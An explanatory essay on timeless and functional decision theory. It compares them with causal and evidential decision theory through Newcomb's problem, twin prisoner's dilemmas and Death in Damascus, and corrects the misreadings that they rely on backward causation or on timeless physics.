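# Common misconceptions about timeless and functional decision theory

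## What timeless and functional decision theory say

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and wants. Most philosophers in the field favour one of two theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are.

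Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are earlier and later versions of a third view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, presented TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, presented FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Both start from the idea that an agent's reasoning carries out a fixed mathematical rule, the agent's decision function, which leads from beliefs, goals and observations to an action. Anything else that runs the same rule on the same inputs, or models the rule accurately, will arrive at the same action. On both theories, the agent should therefore choose as if it were setting the rule's output in all those places at once.

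The three theories agree when everything that varies with the agent's act is caused by it, as in the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. They disagree when there is a predictor, meaning anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor whose forecasts in similar cases have been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has left and the contents of the opaque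 box are fixed.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Yet nearly all one-boxers leave rich, while nearly all two-boxers leave with $1,000. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus and argues for two-boxing in every version of the problem that could be staged with present technology. The one-boxing answer below is therefore not the accepted one. The problem is useful here because the three theories reach their answers in clearly different ways.

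### What the theories have in common

All three are theories of expected utility. A utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to represent it. To get the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a one-in-four chance of $100 comes to $25. The agent then chooses the option with the highest total.

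The theories disagree about which probabilities to use. For each option, the agent has to form a picture of how the world would look if it took that option. Yudkowsky and Soares call this picture a hypothetical and compare it to notes on scratch paper, since the agent builds it from its beliefs, uses it to score one option and then discards it. It need not be a belief itself or describe a world that exists or could exist. The philosopher James Joyce observed in 1999 that evidential and causal theorists agree about how to value prospects and disagree only about the standpoint from which to assess an act. Yudkowsky and Soares place FDT in the same scheme, as another way of building hypotheticals. They also invent three characters who each follow one theory exactly, Eve for EDT, Carl for CDT and Fiona for FDT.

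### Eve: conditioning on the act

Eve asks which act would be the best news to hear that she had taken. In the notation of Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, very slightly simplified, she gives each act the score

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here EU is expected utility, *a* is the act under assessment, and *s* is a state of the world, such as "the opaque box is full". Σ means that Eve adds up the terms for all the possible states, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that the act and the state produce together. P is Eve's probability function, which gives her degrees of confidence. P(s | a), read "the probability of *s* given *a*", is how confident she is in *s* on the supposition that she does *a*. Philosophers call this conditioning on the act, and it works the same way as learning a fact and adjusting her other beliefs to fit.

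MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain where such a number could come from. Eve could watch similar agents face the same choice, record what each one did and got, and work out the number from those records without needing any view about what causes what.

For Newcomb's problem the record is easy to imagine. Given that an agent one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given that an agent two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Eve one-boxes. (Readers who check this against the 2017 paper will find $999,000 printed as Eve's figure for one-boxing. That is a slip: the same sentence gives the probability as 0.99, and the paper prints the correct $990,000 a few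 pages later, for Fiona.)

One-boxing would still score higher with a predictor far less accurate than 99%. With these prizes, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough, provided the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of agent. Neal relies on this to argue that someone could really stage the problem, using a predictor who works from statistical patterns and has no uncanny powers.

### Carl: intervening on the act

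Carl asks which of his acts would have the best effects. His formula differs from Eve's in one place:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

The new symbol, do, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention. Carl's model of the world includes a graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Carl intervenes on a variable by setting its value directly and then updating only the variables he can reach from it by following the arrows. All other variables keep the probabilities they had before.

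Carl's graph of Newcomb's problem starts with his predisposition to choose one way or the other. One arrow runs from it to his act, another runs to the prediction, and a third runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. His winnings depend on the act and the contents of the box. When Carl sets the act directly, he cuts the arrow from his predisposition to the act. The act then carries no information about his predisposition, so it carries none about the prediction or the box.

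A hypothetical experiment shows how Carl differs from Eve. MacDermott and colleagues note that estimating Carl's probabilities would require more than observation. Someone would have to randomly assign an act to each agent in a group of similar agents, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. In such a trial, the one-boxers would find the million no more often than the two-boxers.

So Carl assigns the same probability, p, to the box being full whichever act he considers. One-boxing scores p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing scores p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing scores $1,000 more whatever p is, so Carl takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this argument too and has almost certainly left the opaque box empty, in which case Carl gets $1,000.

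### Two calculators

Fiona needs a concept that neither Eve nor Carl uses. Suppose two well-made calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both computing 6288 + 1048. You look at one and see 7336. You can now be nearly sure that the other also shows 7336, although no signal has passed between them and neither display caused the other. They agree because both are computing the same sum.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They write that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function, meaning that both would behave differently if the function's output were different. The agreement need not be perfect. The possibility that a stray cosmic ray could flip a digit in one calculator weakens the inference from one display to the other but does not eliminate it.

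Suppose that two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both happen to be pink. Their colours match, just as their sums do. But if the Paris calculator's owner had bought a green one instead, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. The colours are correlated but not subjunctively dependent.

On this account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever the calculator shows, the calculator's output causes what the scribe writes, and the scribe's note would have been different had the output been different. But subjunctive dependence does not require a causal connection. One could attribute the agreement between two calculators on Earth to a common cause, such as the invention of arithmetic or the microchip, so Yudkowsky and Soares move the second calculator to the far side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic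 independently. The displays would still agree, even though they would have no common cause.

An earlier example about calculators explains why Yudkowsky thought ordinary causal graphs were missing something. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 forum post, a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you know the complete physical state of each machine before it starts, the usual rules for causal graphs imply that your uncertainty about one display should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. Yet when you read 56,088 on Mars, you know what Venus shows, because what you didn't know was the answer to the multiplication, which is the same for both. Yudkowsky therefore added a node to the graph for the unknown result of the computation, with arrows to both displays. TDT treats the agent's own decision in the same way.

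### Fiona: intervening on the output of the function

Fiona asks which output of her decision function would give the best outcome. Her formula is Carl's with a different variable inside the brackets:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

G is her graph of what depends on what, including both causal dependence and logical dependence of the kind in the calculator example. FDT(P, G) is the variable in her model for the output of her decision procedure when it runs on her probabilities P and graph G. The full version in the 2017 paper also takes the agent's observations as an input, but in Newcomb's problem there is nothing relevant to observe, so that input can be left out.

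A model that contains a variable named after the model is in a sense circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this circularity is harmless. Fiona can include the variable without knowing its value, and Stephen Kleene's standard theorem of computability shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

In Fiona's graph, the variable for her decision function replaces Carl's predisposition. One arrow runs from it to her act and another to the prediction, because the predictor made the forecast by modelling how she decides. If she sets the function's output to one-boxing, she one-boxes and the chance of a full box is 0.99. If she sets it to two-boxing, she two-boxes and the chance falls to 0.01. Her expected payoffs are the same as those Eve calculated, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes.

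Eve and Fiona agree here for different reasons. Fiona considers whether the prediction depends on her decision function, which it may not, even if the predictor has a good record. Levinstein and Soares illustrate this with a variant in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and she knows the predictor looked only at eye colour. The forecast would have been the same whatever her decision function put out, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Neal's realistic predictors, who use a physical examination and facts such as a person's age and school grades, fall somewhere between modelling the agent's reasoning and checking only her eye colour. It is not obvious what Fiona should do when she meets one.

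Fiona also faces a difficulty that Carl doesn't. A mathematical function has only one output for a given input. If Fiona's function in fact outputs "one-box", then a world in which it outputs "two-box" on the same input is as impossible as a world in which 6288 + 1048 doesn't equal 7336. Yet to weigh her options, she has to ask what would happen in such a world. A "what if" question with a logically impossible premise is called a counterpossible, and no one has a satisfactory general theory of how to answer one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula works only if someone supplies a graph showing what depends on the decision function. This is easy in Newcomb's problem, where the story nearly specifies the graph, but they have no method for working out the graph from observation and experiment in messier cases. They think the obstacle is technical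 and not a flaw in principle, and they have fair grounds for hope, because mathematicians do reason sensibly about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false.

### Where the disagreement lies

Fiona leaves the other $1,000 even though she knows that she is a one-boxer and is therefore 99% sure that the million is there. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she evaluates two-boxing by imagining that her decision function had a different output, and in that case the box is probably empty. She does not hold her present confidence that the box is full fixed, because that confidence depends on the output she is imagining to be different.

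Carl will say that this is the mistake, because the box's contents are already settled and, in either column of the table, she gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. Philosophers call this the argument from dominance, meaning that one option is better than another whatever the state of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares object that "whatever the state of the world" depends on an unstated choice about what to hold fixed. Carl holds the prediction fixed while he varies the act. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If one instead holds fixed the link between decision and prediction, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer. They conclude that each theory has its own version of dominance, and that an appeal to dominance only restates the theory behind it.

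Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) prefer to judge decision theories by which agents end up with more, but a causal decision theorist need not accept that test. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. He holds that two-boxing is rational there, while granting that almost all the one-boxers leave with a million, because he thinks the set-up rewards people who choose irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares counter that the predictor rewards a predictable act, however the agent arrives at it. Newcomb's problem alone cannot settle the dispute. Levinstein and Soares concede that intuitions about it are too sharply divided to decide anything, so they argue for FDT mainly from other cases.

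### From TDT to FDT

Yudkowsky's 2009 forum post came out of a discussion on the website LessWrong, where Wei Dai had just proposed a closely related theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The long manuscript on TDT followed in 2010. The two papers on FDT both appeared in 2017. MIRI released a first version of the shorter one, by Levinstein and Soares, in March and the longer one, by Yudkowsky and Soares, in October. According to MIRI's *New paper: "Functional Decision Theory"*, the longer one was drafted first, and the shorter one grew out of material cut from it. No philosophy journal published the longer paper, and Schwarz was a referee for one that rejected it. Levinstein and Soares published the shorter one in the *Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020.

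TDT and FDT differ mainly in how an agent should use its observations. A TDT agent updates on what it has seen and then chooses, which MIRI's *New paper: "Cheating Death in Damascus"* (2017) calls a mistake. An FDT agent uses an observation only to determine which variable it intervenes on, namely the output of its function given that observation. It still considers the possibilities that the observation seems to rule out. The two theories disagree about a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads it pays a large prize, but only to agents it predicts would hand over a small sum on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the small sum. A TDT agent refuses because it has seen the coin land tails. An FDT agent of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares intended pays, because paying does best over both ways the coin could have fallen.

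Even people close to the work disagree about whether FDT includes TDT. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation among researchers that Rob Bensinger posted in 2021, Abram Demski treats FDT as a framework broad enough to include TDT, while Bensinger thinks FDT's authors meant to exclude it. Scott Garrabrant, another participant, sees FDT's central idea as that an agent should identify with its algorithm and not with one physical body. TDT shares this idea. Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary of TDT in his 2009 post begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

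The six common misreadings concern this shared idea, so the differences between the two theories mostly don't matter here. The misreadings are that the agent's choice retroactively causes the prediction; that "timeless" commits the theory to a physics without time; that the theory is the same as EDT; that it applies only to agents who can read each other's source code; that it has the agent choose which decision procedure to have, when the agent chooses only the procedure's output; and that its followers must give in to threats.

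## Backward causation

When Fiona imagines taking both boxes, she imagines the opaque box empty, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim that her choice changes the past and fills the box. If one-boxing did work by putting money into a box the predictor had already closed, anyone who doubts that this can happen would have reason enough to dismiss the theory.

The proponents' wording is partly to blame for this misreading. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, in a sense, a reliable forecast "depends on which action the agent will take in the future". They also fault CDT agents for not imagining that they can control certain correlations between their acts and their surroundings. Yudkowsky ended his 2010 manuscript by proposing that a decision determines its outcome even when the outcome is already fixed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT for related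 reasons, called a 2021 essay *Can You Control the Past?* and answered that in a sense you can. People ordinarily control things by causing changes in them, so readers who see "control" and "the past" together will naturally think of backward causation.

Late in their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this confusion by imagining a critic who holds that FDT agents have mistaken views of causality, and that Newcomb's problem and similar problems happen to reward the mistake. The blog post *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* reports a blunter version of the objection, aimed at one-boxing in general, which says that once the money is or isn't in the box, no decision can magically make it appear or disappear. This claim is true, and a follower of FDT can fully accept it.

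### The order of events

Yudkowsky's manuscript describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which every step is open to view. Andy is an agent whose mind runs on a computer, so experimenters can copy him exactly, together with his surroundings. They run the copy through the experiment first and fill the opaque box according to what the copy does. If Andy is a one-boxer, the morning goes like this:

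| Time | Event | What causes it |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The experimenters copy Andy, who already reasons in a certain way | Their plan, and Andy's state at 7:00 |
| Soon after | The copy hears the offer and one-boxes | The copied state |
| Soon after that | The experimenters put $1,000,000 in the opaque box | The copy's choice |
| 8:00 | Andy hears the same offer and one-boxes | Andy's own state at 7:00 |

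Every cause in the table comes before its effect. Nothing Andy does at 8:00 influences the box, as stated in the manuscript. The forecast matches the choice because Andy and his copy start from the same state and work through the same question, so they arrive at the same answer, much as the two calculators did.

Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for a predictor who, instead of running a copy of the agent, relies on a mental model or on notes on scratch paper. Fiona's way of reasoning still exists first, then the predictor models it, and later Fiona carries it out. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she never appeals in her reasoning to "a belief in retrocausal physics", meaning physics in which later events cause earlier ones. If Fiona understands modern physics, she will say that information cannot travel backwards in time.

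Another reason to doubt that FDT relies on backward causation is that such causation would make FDT unnecessary. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only after seeing what you take. Yudkowsky notes that any decision theorist would then take only that box. Carl, who follows CDT, one-boxes too, because his choice now causes the contents. If choices could cause the contents of boxes closed earlier, Carl would have the same reason to one-box. FDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem only because the choice does not cause the contents.

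Andy could even arrive at one-boxing by ordinary forward causation. The copy hears the same recording as the original, so Andy cannot tell which of them he is. The forum post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* discusses an argument of this kind, which a critic of FDT had heard from many of its supporters. According to this argument, you may be the simulation, in which case your one-boxing causes the box to be filled. Suppose Andy gives himself an even chance of being the copy and cares only about how much money the original ends up with. If he is the copy, one-boxing causes a gain of $1,000,000. If he is the original, it costs $1,000. By Carl's own rule, one-boxing is therefore better by $499,500 on average. But this argument requires a simulation that Andy could mistake himself for, whereas FDT's argument applies equally to a predictor who works from notes.

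### Arrows and loops

Readers can also misread the diagrams in the 2010 manuscript. The diagrams contain a node for Andy's abstract computation, with one arrow to his choice at 8:00 and another to the copy's choice an hour earlier. When the predictor's method is imperfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow directly from Andy's computation to the forecast. A reader who mistook the computation node for the act at 8:00 would see an arrow pointing into the past.

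The node stands for the answer to a question, which has no date, just as the product of two numbers has none. Yudkowsky warns against reading the diagram as if mathematics physically acted on the world. He says our *uncertainty* about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, because learning the result in one place tells us what to expect in another. He draws the arrow towards the forecast for a practical reason. Changing how Andy reasons would lead a good predictor to forecast something else, whereas changing the forecast would not affect Andy. Yudkowsky admits that this is somewhat ad hoc.

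He is much firmer about loops. A causal diagram of this kind may not contain two events that cause each other, and he argues that physics supports this rule. Apparent exceptions come from grouping many events together. Employment and inflation in 2005 may have affected each other, but a more detailed record would show thousands of separate decisions to hire, fire and change prices, each affecting only later ones. Only a time machine could produce a true loop, and he grants in a footnote that he will have to revise the section if someone invents one.

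### A twin in another room

The clearest test of the misreading is a problem that can do without a past. In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, which the philosopher David Lewis discussed in 1979, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares give these payoffs to the agent:

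| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The twin's payoffs mirror Fiona's. They are those of Newcomb's problem, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box, and Lewis showed that the two problems have the same structure. Carl defects because his act has no effect on his twin and, whatever the twin does, defecting gets him an extra $1,000. The twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. Fiona asks what the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. If it leads to cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if it leads to defection, both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates.

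The story does not mention when the twin chooses. If the twin chose on Monday and the agent chooses on Tuesday, the case most closely matches Newcomb's problem, and readers are most likely to suspect backward causation. If the twin chooses on Wednesday instead, the rooms are still sealed, so Carl still defects, and Fiona's reasoning doesn't change. It also stays the same if both choose at the same instant. Explaining Fiona's verdict by hidden influences would require one that travels back in time in the Monday version, one that travels forward through sealed walls in the Wednesday version, and one that takes no time in the simultaneous version. It is much simpler to suppose that she doesn't rely on any influence. Her calculation uses the fact that she and her twin are working out the same answer, and it doesn't depend on when either of them chooses.

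Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, follow Lewis in observing that the forecast in Newcomb's problem need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no causal influence on what ends up in the box. People telling the story put the forecast first because that order makes the lack of influence obvious.

### Determining without changing

Yudkowsky defends saying that Fiona "determines" what is in the box even if her choice doesn't affect it. He uses a variant of Newcomb's problem that the writer Martin Gardner published in 1974. Both boxes are transparent, and the second one holds a slip of paper with a very large whole number on it. If the number is prime, which the agent can't check, she gets $1,000,000. The predictor wrote down a prime if and only if it forecast that she would take only that box. Gardner remarked that an act of will obviously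 can't change a number from prime to composite.

Yudkowsky agrees with Gardner completely, and adds that nothing we do can change our own decisions either. Something changes if it is different at two times, as when an egg is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. A decision made at eight o'clock has only one value, with no earlier version to compare it with. Tomorrow will also go only one way, because there is no second time-scale on which it first goes one way and then another. When we "change the future", only our forecast of it changes. Yet people do settle what they will do, and he proposes to call this determining the outcome instead of changing it.

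In a small-number version of the prime problem, suppose the predictor has two slips ready, one with 97, which is prime, and one with 91, which is 7 × 13. (A real version would need numbers far too large to check.) If Fiona is a one-boxer, the predictor puts out the 97. Her decision has no effect on whether either number is prime. When she imagines taking both boxes, she should imagine the 91 slip in the box, rather than imagine that 97 is composite. As in counterfactual mugging, she still considers a possibility that her observation seems to rule out.

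Another of Yudkowsky's examples has no predictor. Someone tells you, without warning, that you will get $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that you would raise your hand now. You will also get $1,000 if you keep your hand still. In this example, the laws of nature are deterministic, so each state of the universe implies exactly one future.

Carl keeps his hand still. He reasons that the state of the universe a minute ago is fixed, so he either has the million coming or he doesn't, and he may as well take the thousand. Fiona raises her hand and collects the million. The earlier state of the universe already implied that she would raise her hand, but one step in that implication was her own reasoning, in which she chose the million over the thousand. On Yudkowsky's account, she controls and determines a logical fact about the past without physically changing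 anything in it.

This is a strange thing to say, and FDT is only part of the reason. In a deterministic world, every ordinary choice settles what the past implied. If you have toast for breakfast, then the state of the universe last week implied that you would. We can usually ignore such facts because nobody pays us based on them, but Carl's policy is to ignore them even when someone does.

### A power the agent lacks

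A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still object that Fiona reasons *as if* she had power over the box, when she has none. Gallow describes an illusion of this sort in *Decision and foreknowledge*, using a problem called No Difference. You may take either the left box or the right box. Each box contains $100 if a predictor forecast that you would take the left one, and $10 if it forecast that you would take the right one. You are certain that the forecast is accurate.

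According to CDT, you have no reason to prefer either box, since both have the same contents. Most people still feel drawn to the left one. Gallow suggests, on behalf of causal decision theorists, that these people confuse control over what it is reasonable to believe with control over the money. Leaning towards the left box gives you evidence that it contains $100, but doesn't affect what is in it. The difference is clearer if you imagine watching a friend choose when you can see into the boxes. The friend would be willing to pay up to $90 for the left box, which looks like throwing money away if you can see $100 in both.

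Gallow aims this objection at evidential decision theorists, but it also applies to Fiona, provided the predictor works by modelling her. She too would pay up to $90. She can answer that the onlooker sees $100 only because she is someone who takes the left box, and that people who take the right box for free find $10. This is the dispute over Newcomb's problem again, and the example doesn't settle it. But it does show that the objection doesn't depend on the misreading, because Gallow's onlooker can know that Fiona believes in ordinary physics and still think she is wasting her money.

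The objection is stronger against FDT than against EDT because Fiona's hypotheticals are counterpossible. Nobody can make a function return an output that it doesn't return, so it is unclear why she should base her decision on a world that could not exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents are in the same position. If the world is deterministic, Carl can really do only one thing, but in order to choose he still has to imagine doing others, which were never going to happen. They explain this using types and tokens. The word "the" is a single type, and each printed "the" is a token of it. Carl imagines a change in one token, his own act here and now, while Fiona imagines a change in the type, of which her act and the predictor's model of it are both tokens. They argue that any principled objection to saying that Fiona controls the type would also show that a deterministic Carl does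 not control the token.

This parity covers only deterministic agents, as its proponents acknowledge. A causal decision theorist who thinks that human choices are partly a matter of chance can still insist that all of Carl's options are open. That reply helps only a little, though, because if a predictor is right 99% of the time, little about the choices it predicts is left to chance.

A more important difference is the kind of impossibility involved. Carl's one-boxing conflicts with the past and the laws of nature taken together, but it doesn't contradict itself. We can describe a world where he takes one box because the past was slightly different or something made his hand slip. In the 2010 manuscript, the causal decision theorist proposes a test of this kind, in which an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the button for one box and we see how much money comes out. The experiment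 is coherent, and its result would be the one Carl expects. But no experiment could make Fiona's function have a different output on the same input. Carl also has a method for filling in the details of what he imagines, which Fiona still lacks, so the parity fails in both respects.

Yudkowsky originally claimed that TDT's hypotheticals were better than causal decision theory's, not just as good. He conceded that a TDT agent imagines impossible worlds, but held that it does not *know* they are impossible, since it has not yet worked out its own decision. The causal agent imagines a world that is visibly inconsistent, in which Andy and his exact copy give different answers to the same question. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because it depends on a perfect copy and on the agent's ignorance of its own choice. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, a world in which it has made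 a mistake is unlikely but consistent. Fiona, moreover, is almost certain that she one-boxes. The manuscript's answer is that she doesn't know this as a logical fact so long as she admits the tiniest possibility that more thinking will change her mind. That may be right, but the argument then relies heavily on a tiny possibility. In the 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only parity, saying that both theories' hypotheticals contain impossibilities and that the difference between them is practical.

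The reply is strongest on the practical difference, because Carl also acts as if he had a power he lacks. The example adapts an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death tells an agent that he will come for her tomorrow. He works from an appointment book that lists where each person will be, and in this version his forecasts are perfect. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Fiona sees that Death will be wherever she is, so she stays and saves the $1,000. Carl imagines his own location changing while Death's stays the same, so Aleppo looks safer when he expects to stay, and Damascus looks safer once he expects to flee.

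Someone then offers to sell Carl, for $1, a truly random coin whose outcome even Death cannot foresee. If he lets the coin choose the city, he has a 50% chance of living. Carl turns it down because his hypotheticals treat Death's location as independent of his own, so he thinks he already has at least an even chance of escape and the coin would add nothing. Yet he also fully believes that he will die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wildly irrational, and say that versions of CDT with more elaborate procedures for settling on a choice do no better.

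So a causal decision theorist cannot dismiss FDT merely because Fiona imagines impossible situations or seems to claim power over fixed things. Carl does both, and in Death in Damascus he loses a chance to survive as a result. The remaining objection is that FDT mostly lacks rules for constructing the impossible situations Fiona imagines, whereas causal decision theory has rules for constructing Carl's. This is a serious gap in FDT's account of "what if" questions, but filling it would not require later events to cause earlier ones.

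### Philosophers who do appeal to causation

Some philosophers do argue about causation itself when they discuss such problems, and their views show what FDT leaves out. Many of their examples involve foreknowledge, which Gallow defines as a belief about future events that those events cause. An oracle has foreknowledge in this sense if what she says today is an effect of what you do tomorrow. Newcomb's predictor does not, because its forecast is an effect of how the agent was before she chose.

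Gallow takes one of these examples from an unpublished paper by Roberts. Two gifts from Santa lie under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, which doesn't affect who opens which. An oracle tells you that the gift you are going to put the sticker on contains the toy. Roberts argues that putting the sticker on your own gift is a rational way to get the toy, and concludes that doing so would *cause* Santa to have given it to you. Roberts really is claiming that a present act has a past effect. Gallow takes it for granted that the conclusion is false.

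Huw Price goes further and revises the notion of causation. Gallow reports that Price thinks decisions made with foreknowledge should push causal decision theorists towards a subjectivist theory of causation, on which what causes what depends partly on the agent's point of view. Bourne and Caddick Bourne similarly say that on Price's view, which he calls "EviCausalism", causal dependence is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen. Price holds that cases of foreknowledge expose a fault in CDT's whole conception of rational choice, and that causal decision theorists should accept the evidential answer.

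Bourne and Caddick Bourne contrast him with Nikk Effingham, who makes a more limited claim. Effingham thinks that in time-travel versions of Newcomb's problem a causal decision theorist should do the equivalent of one-boxing, and may do so for causal reasons, but that CDT is unaffected in other cases. They reject both arguments and maintain that one can coherently keep two-boxing even with news from the future, although the choice may look absurd.

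A one-boxer who follows Price has to defend an unusual account of causation, but Fiona can keep Carl's. She agrees with him about which physical events cause which, and disagrees only about whether causation is all she should consider when she chooses.

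## The word "timeless" and physics

Fiona can keep the ordinary view of time as well as the ordinary view of causation, because neither TDT nor FDT assumes or implies that time is unreal. Someone who meets the phrase "timeless decision theory" without an explanation could easily think otherwise. The misreading has some basis, because Yudkowsky has elsewhere defended something close to the claim that time is unreal.

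The name puzzled readers from the start. At the top of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky quotes Wei Dai's complaint that he could have saved people a lot of guessing by mentioning earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that you can specify exactly but haven't carried out. Nine years later, in a comment on Chris_Leong's post *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), Gordon Seidoh Worley took "timeless" to mean that the theory ignores how little time real agents have to compute. Chris_Leong replied that the word doesn't refer to that. Neither comment was about whether time is real, but both show that people couldn't learn much about the theory from its name.

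### Barbour's physics

Yudkowsky published *Timeless Physics* in 2008 as part of a series of blog posts about quantum mechanics. It draws heavily on *The End of Time*, in which the physicist Julian Barbour proposes that the basic equations of physics don't need a time variable.

The argument starts from the standard description of the state of the universe, a function written ψ(r, t). The variable *r* is an arrangement of all the particles in the universe, *t* is the time, and ψ gives a number, called an amplitude, for each arrangement at each time. Physicists normally use an equation to calculate how these amplitudes change as *t* increases. But nobody observes *t* itself. We tell the time from clocks, such as a wristwatch, a memory of yesterday or the expansion of the universe. These are all arrangements of particles, so they are already part of *r*. Since the universe keeps expanding,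 no arrangement ever recurs, and *r* is enough to tell one moment from another. Barbour concludes that *t* is redundant. Without it, ψ is a single unchanging structure, and time consists of relations between the arrangements inside it.

Yudkowsky found this very persuasive and wrote that he could no longer imagine a universe with "real genuine time" in it. At the top of the post, he said that serious physicists take the idea seriously, but warned that no experiment has confirmed it and that it isn't standard physics.

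The post mentions decision theory only in passing. Alongside Barbour's arguments, Yudkowsky gives an early version of his own argument that nothing we do changes the future. He recalls working it out, probably before he read Barbour, while devising an unpublished "general decision theory of Newcomblike problems". So on his account, he brought the argument from decision theory into his writing about physics, rather than the reverse. The argument doesn't need quantum mechanics, and someone who believes that time is real can accept it. Yudkowsky also advises readers not to rework their moral philosophy on the basis of physics that still seems strange to them.

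### The crystal and the painting

The last chapter of the 2010 manuscript, "A Timeless View of Choice", is the other main source of the misreading. It starts from relativity, which is much better established than Barbour's proposal. In special relativity, observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which distant events are happening now, and none of them is uniquely right. This makes it hard to believe in a single present moment that moves forward everywhere at once. Many people conclude that past, present and future are parts of one four-dimensional whole, usually called the block universe, which Yudkowsky calls a "timeless crystal". The block universe keeps time as one of its four dimensions, so it is a weaker claim than Barbour's.

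Even if the crystal contains what you will do tomorrow and everything that follows, what follows still depends on your decision, because physical laws connect the crystal's parts. In a crystal with a different choice in it, what follows the choice would be different too. Yudkowsky thinks that people who feel choosing is pointless are picturing a painting. If someone dabs fresh paint on one spot of the *Mona Lisa*, the rest of the picture stays the same, and these people imagine that the rest of the future would likewise be the same whatever they chose.

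Yudkowsky had used causal graphs to explain the same mistake in *Timeless Control*, a post from June 2008. Suppose you drop a glass of water and the water spills a second later. A fatalist thinks it would have spilled whatever you did. In effect, the fatalist has drawn a graph in which "determinism" has one arrow to the drop and another to the spill, with no arrow between them. If you intervene on this graph and keep the glass in your hand, the water still spills. In the correct graph, an arrow runs from the drop to the spill, so the same intervention prevents the spill. The future is equally fixed in both graphs, so the fatalist's conclusion doesn't follow from the future being fixed.

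He adds that nobody could calculate the state of the world at 7:30 from its state at 6:30 without also calculating what happens at 7:00, including what people decide then. He also objects to the phrase "already written", because six in the morning is a place within the block, not a time at which the whole block already exists.

Yudkowsky later listed *Timeless Control* among the posts in which he had been explaining TDT without naming it, so the theory and this picture of time are connected. But he uses the picture only to answer an objection, by arguing that choices matter *even if* the future is fixed. One commenter on the post held instead that the past no longer exists, that the future doesn't exist yet, and that "changing the future" means changing what is likely to happen. If this is right, the fatalist's premise is false, and Fiona's reasons for one-boxing are the same as before.

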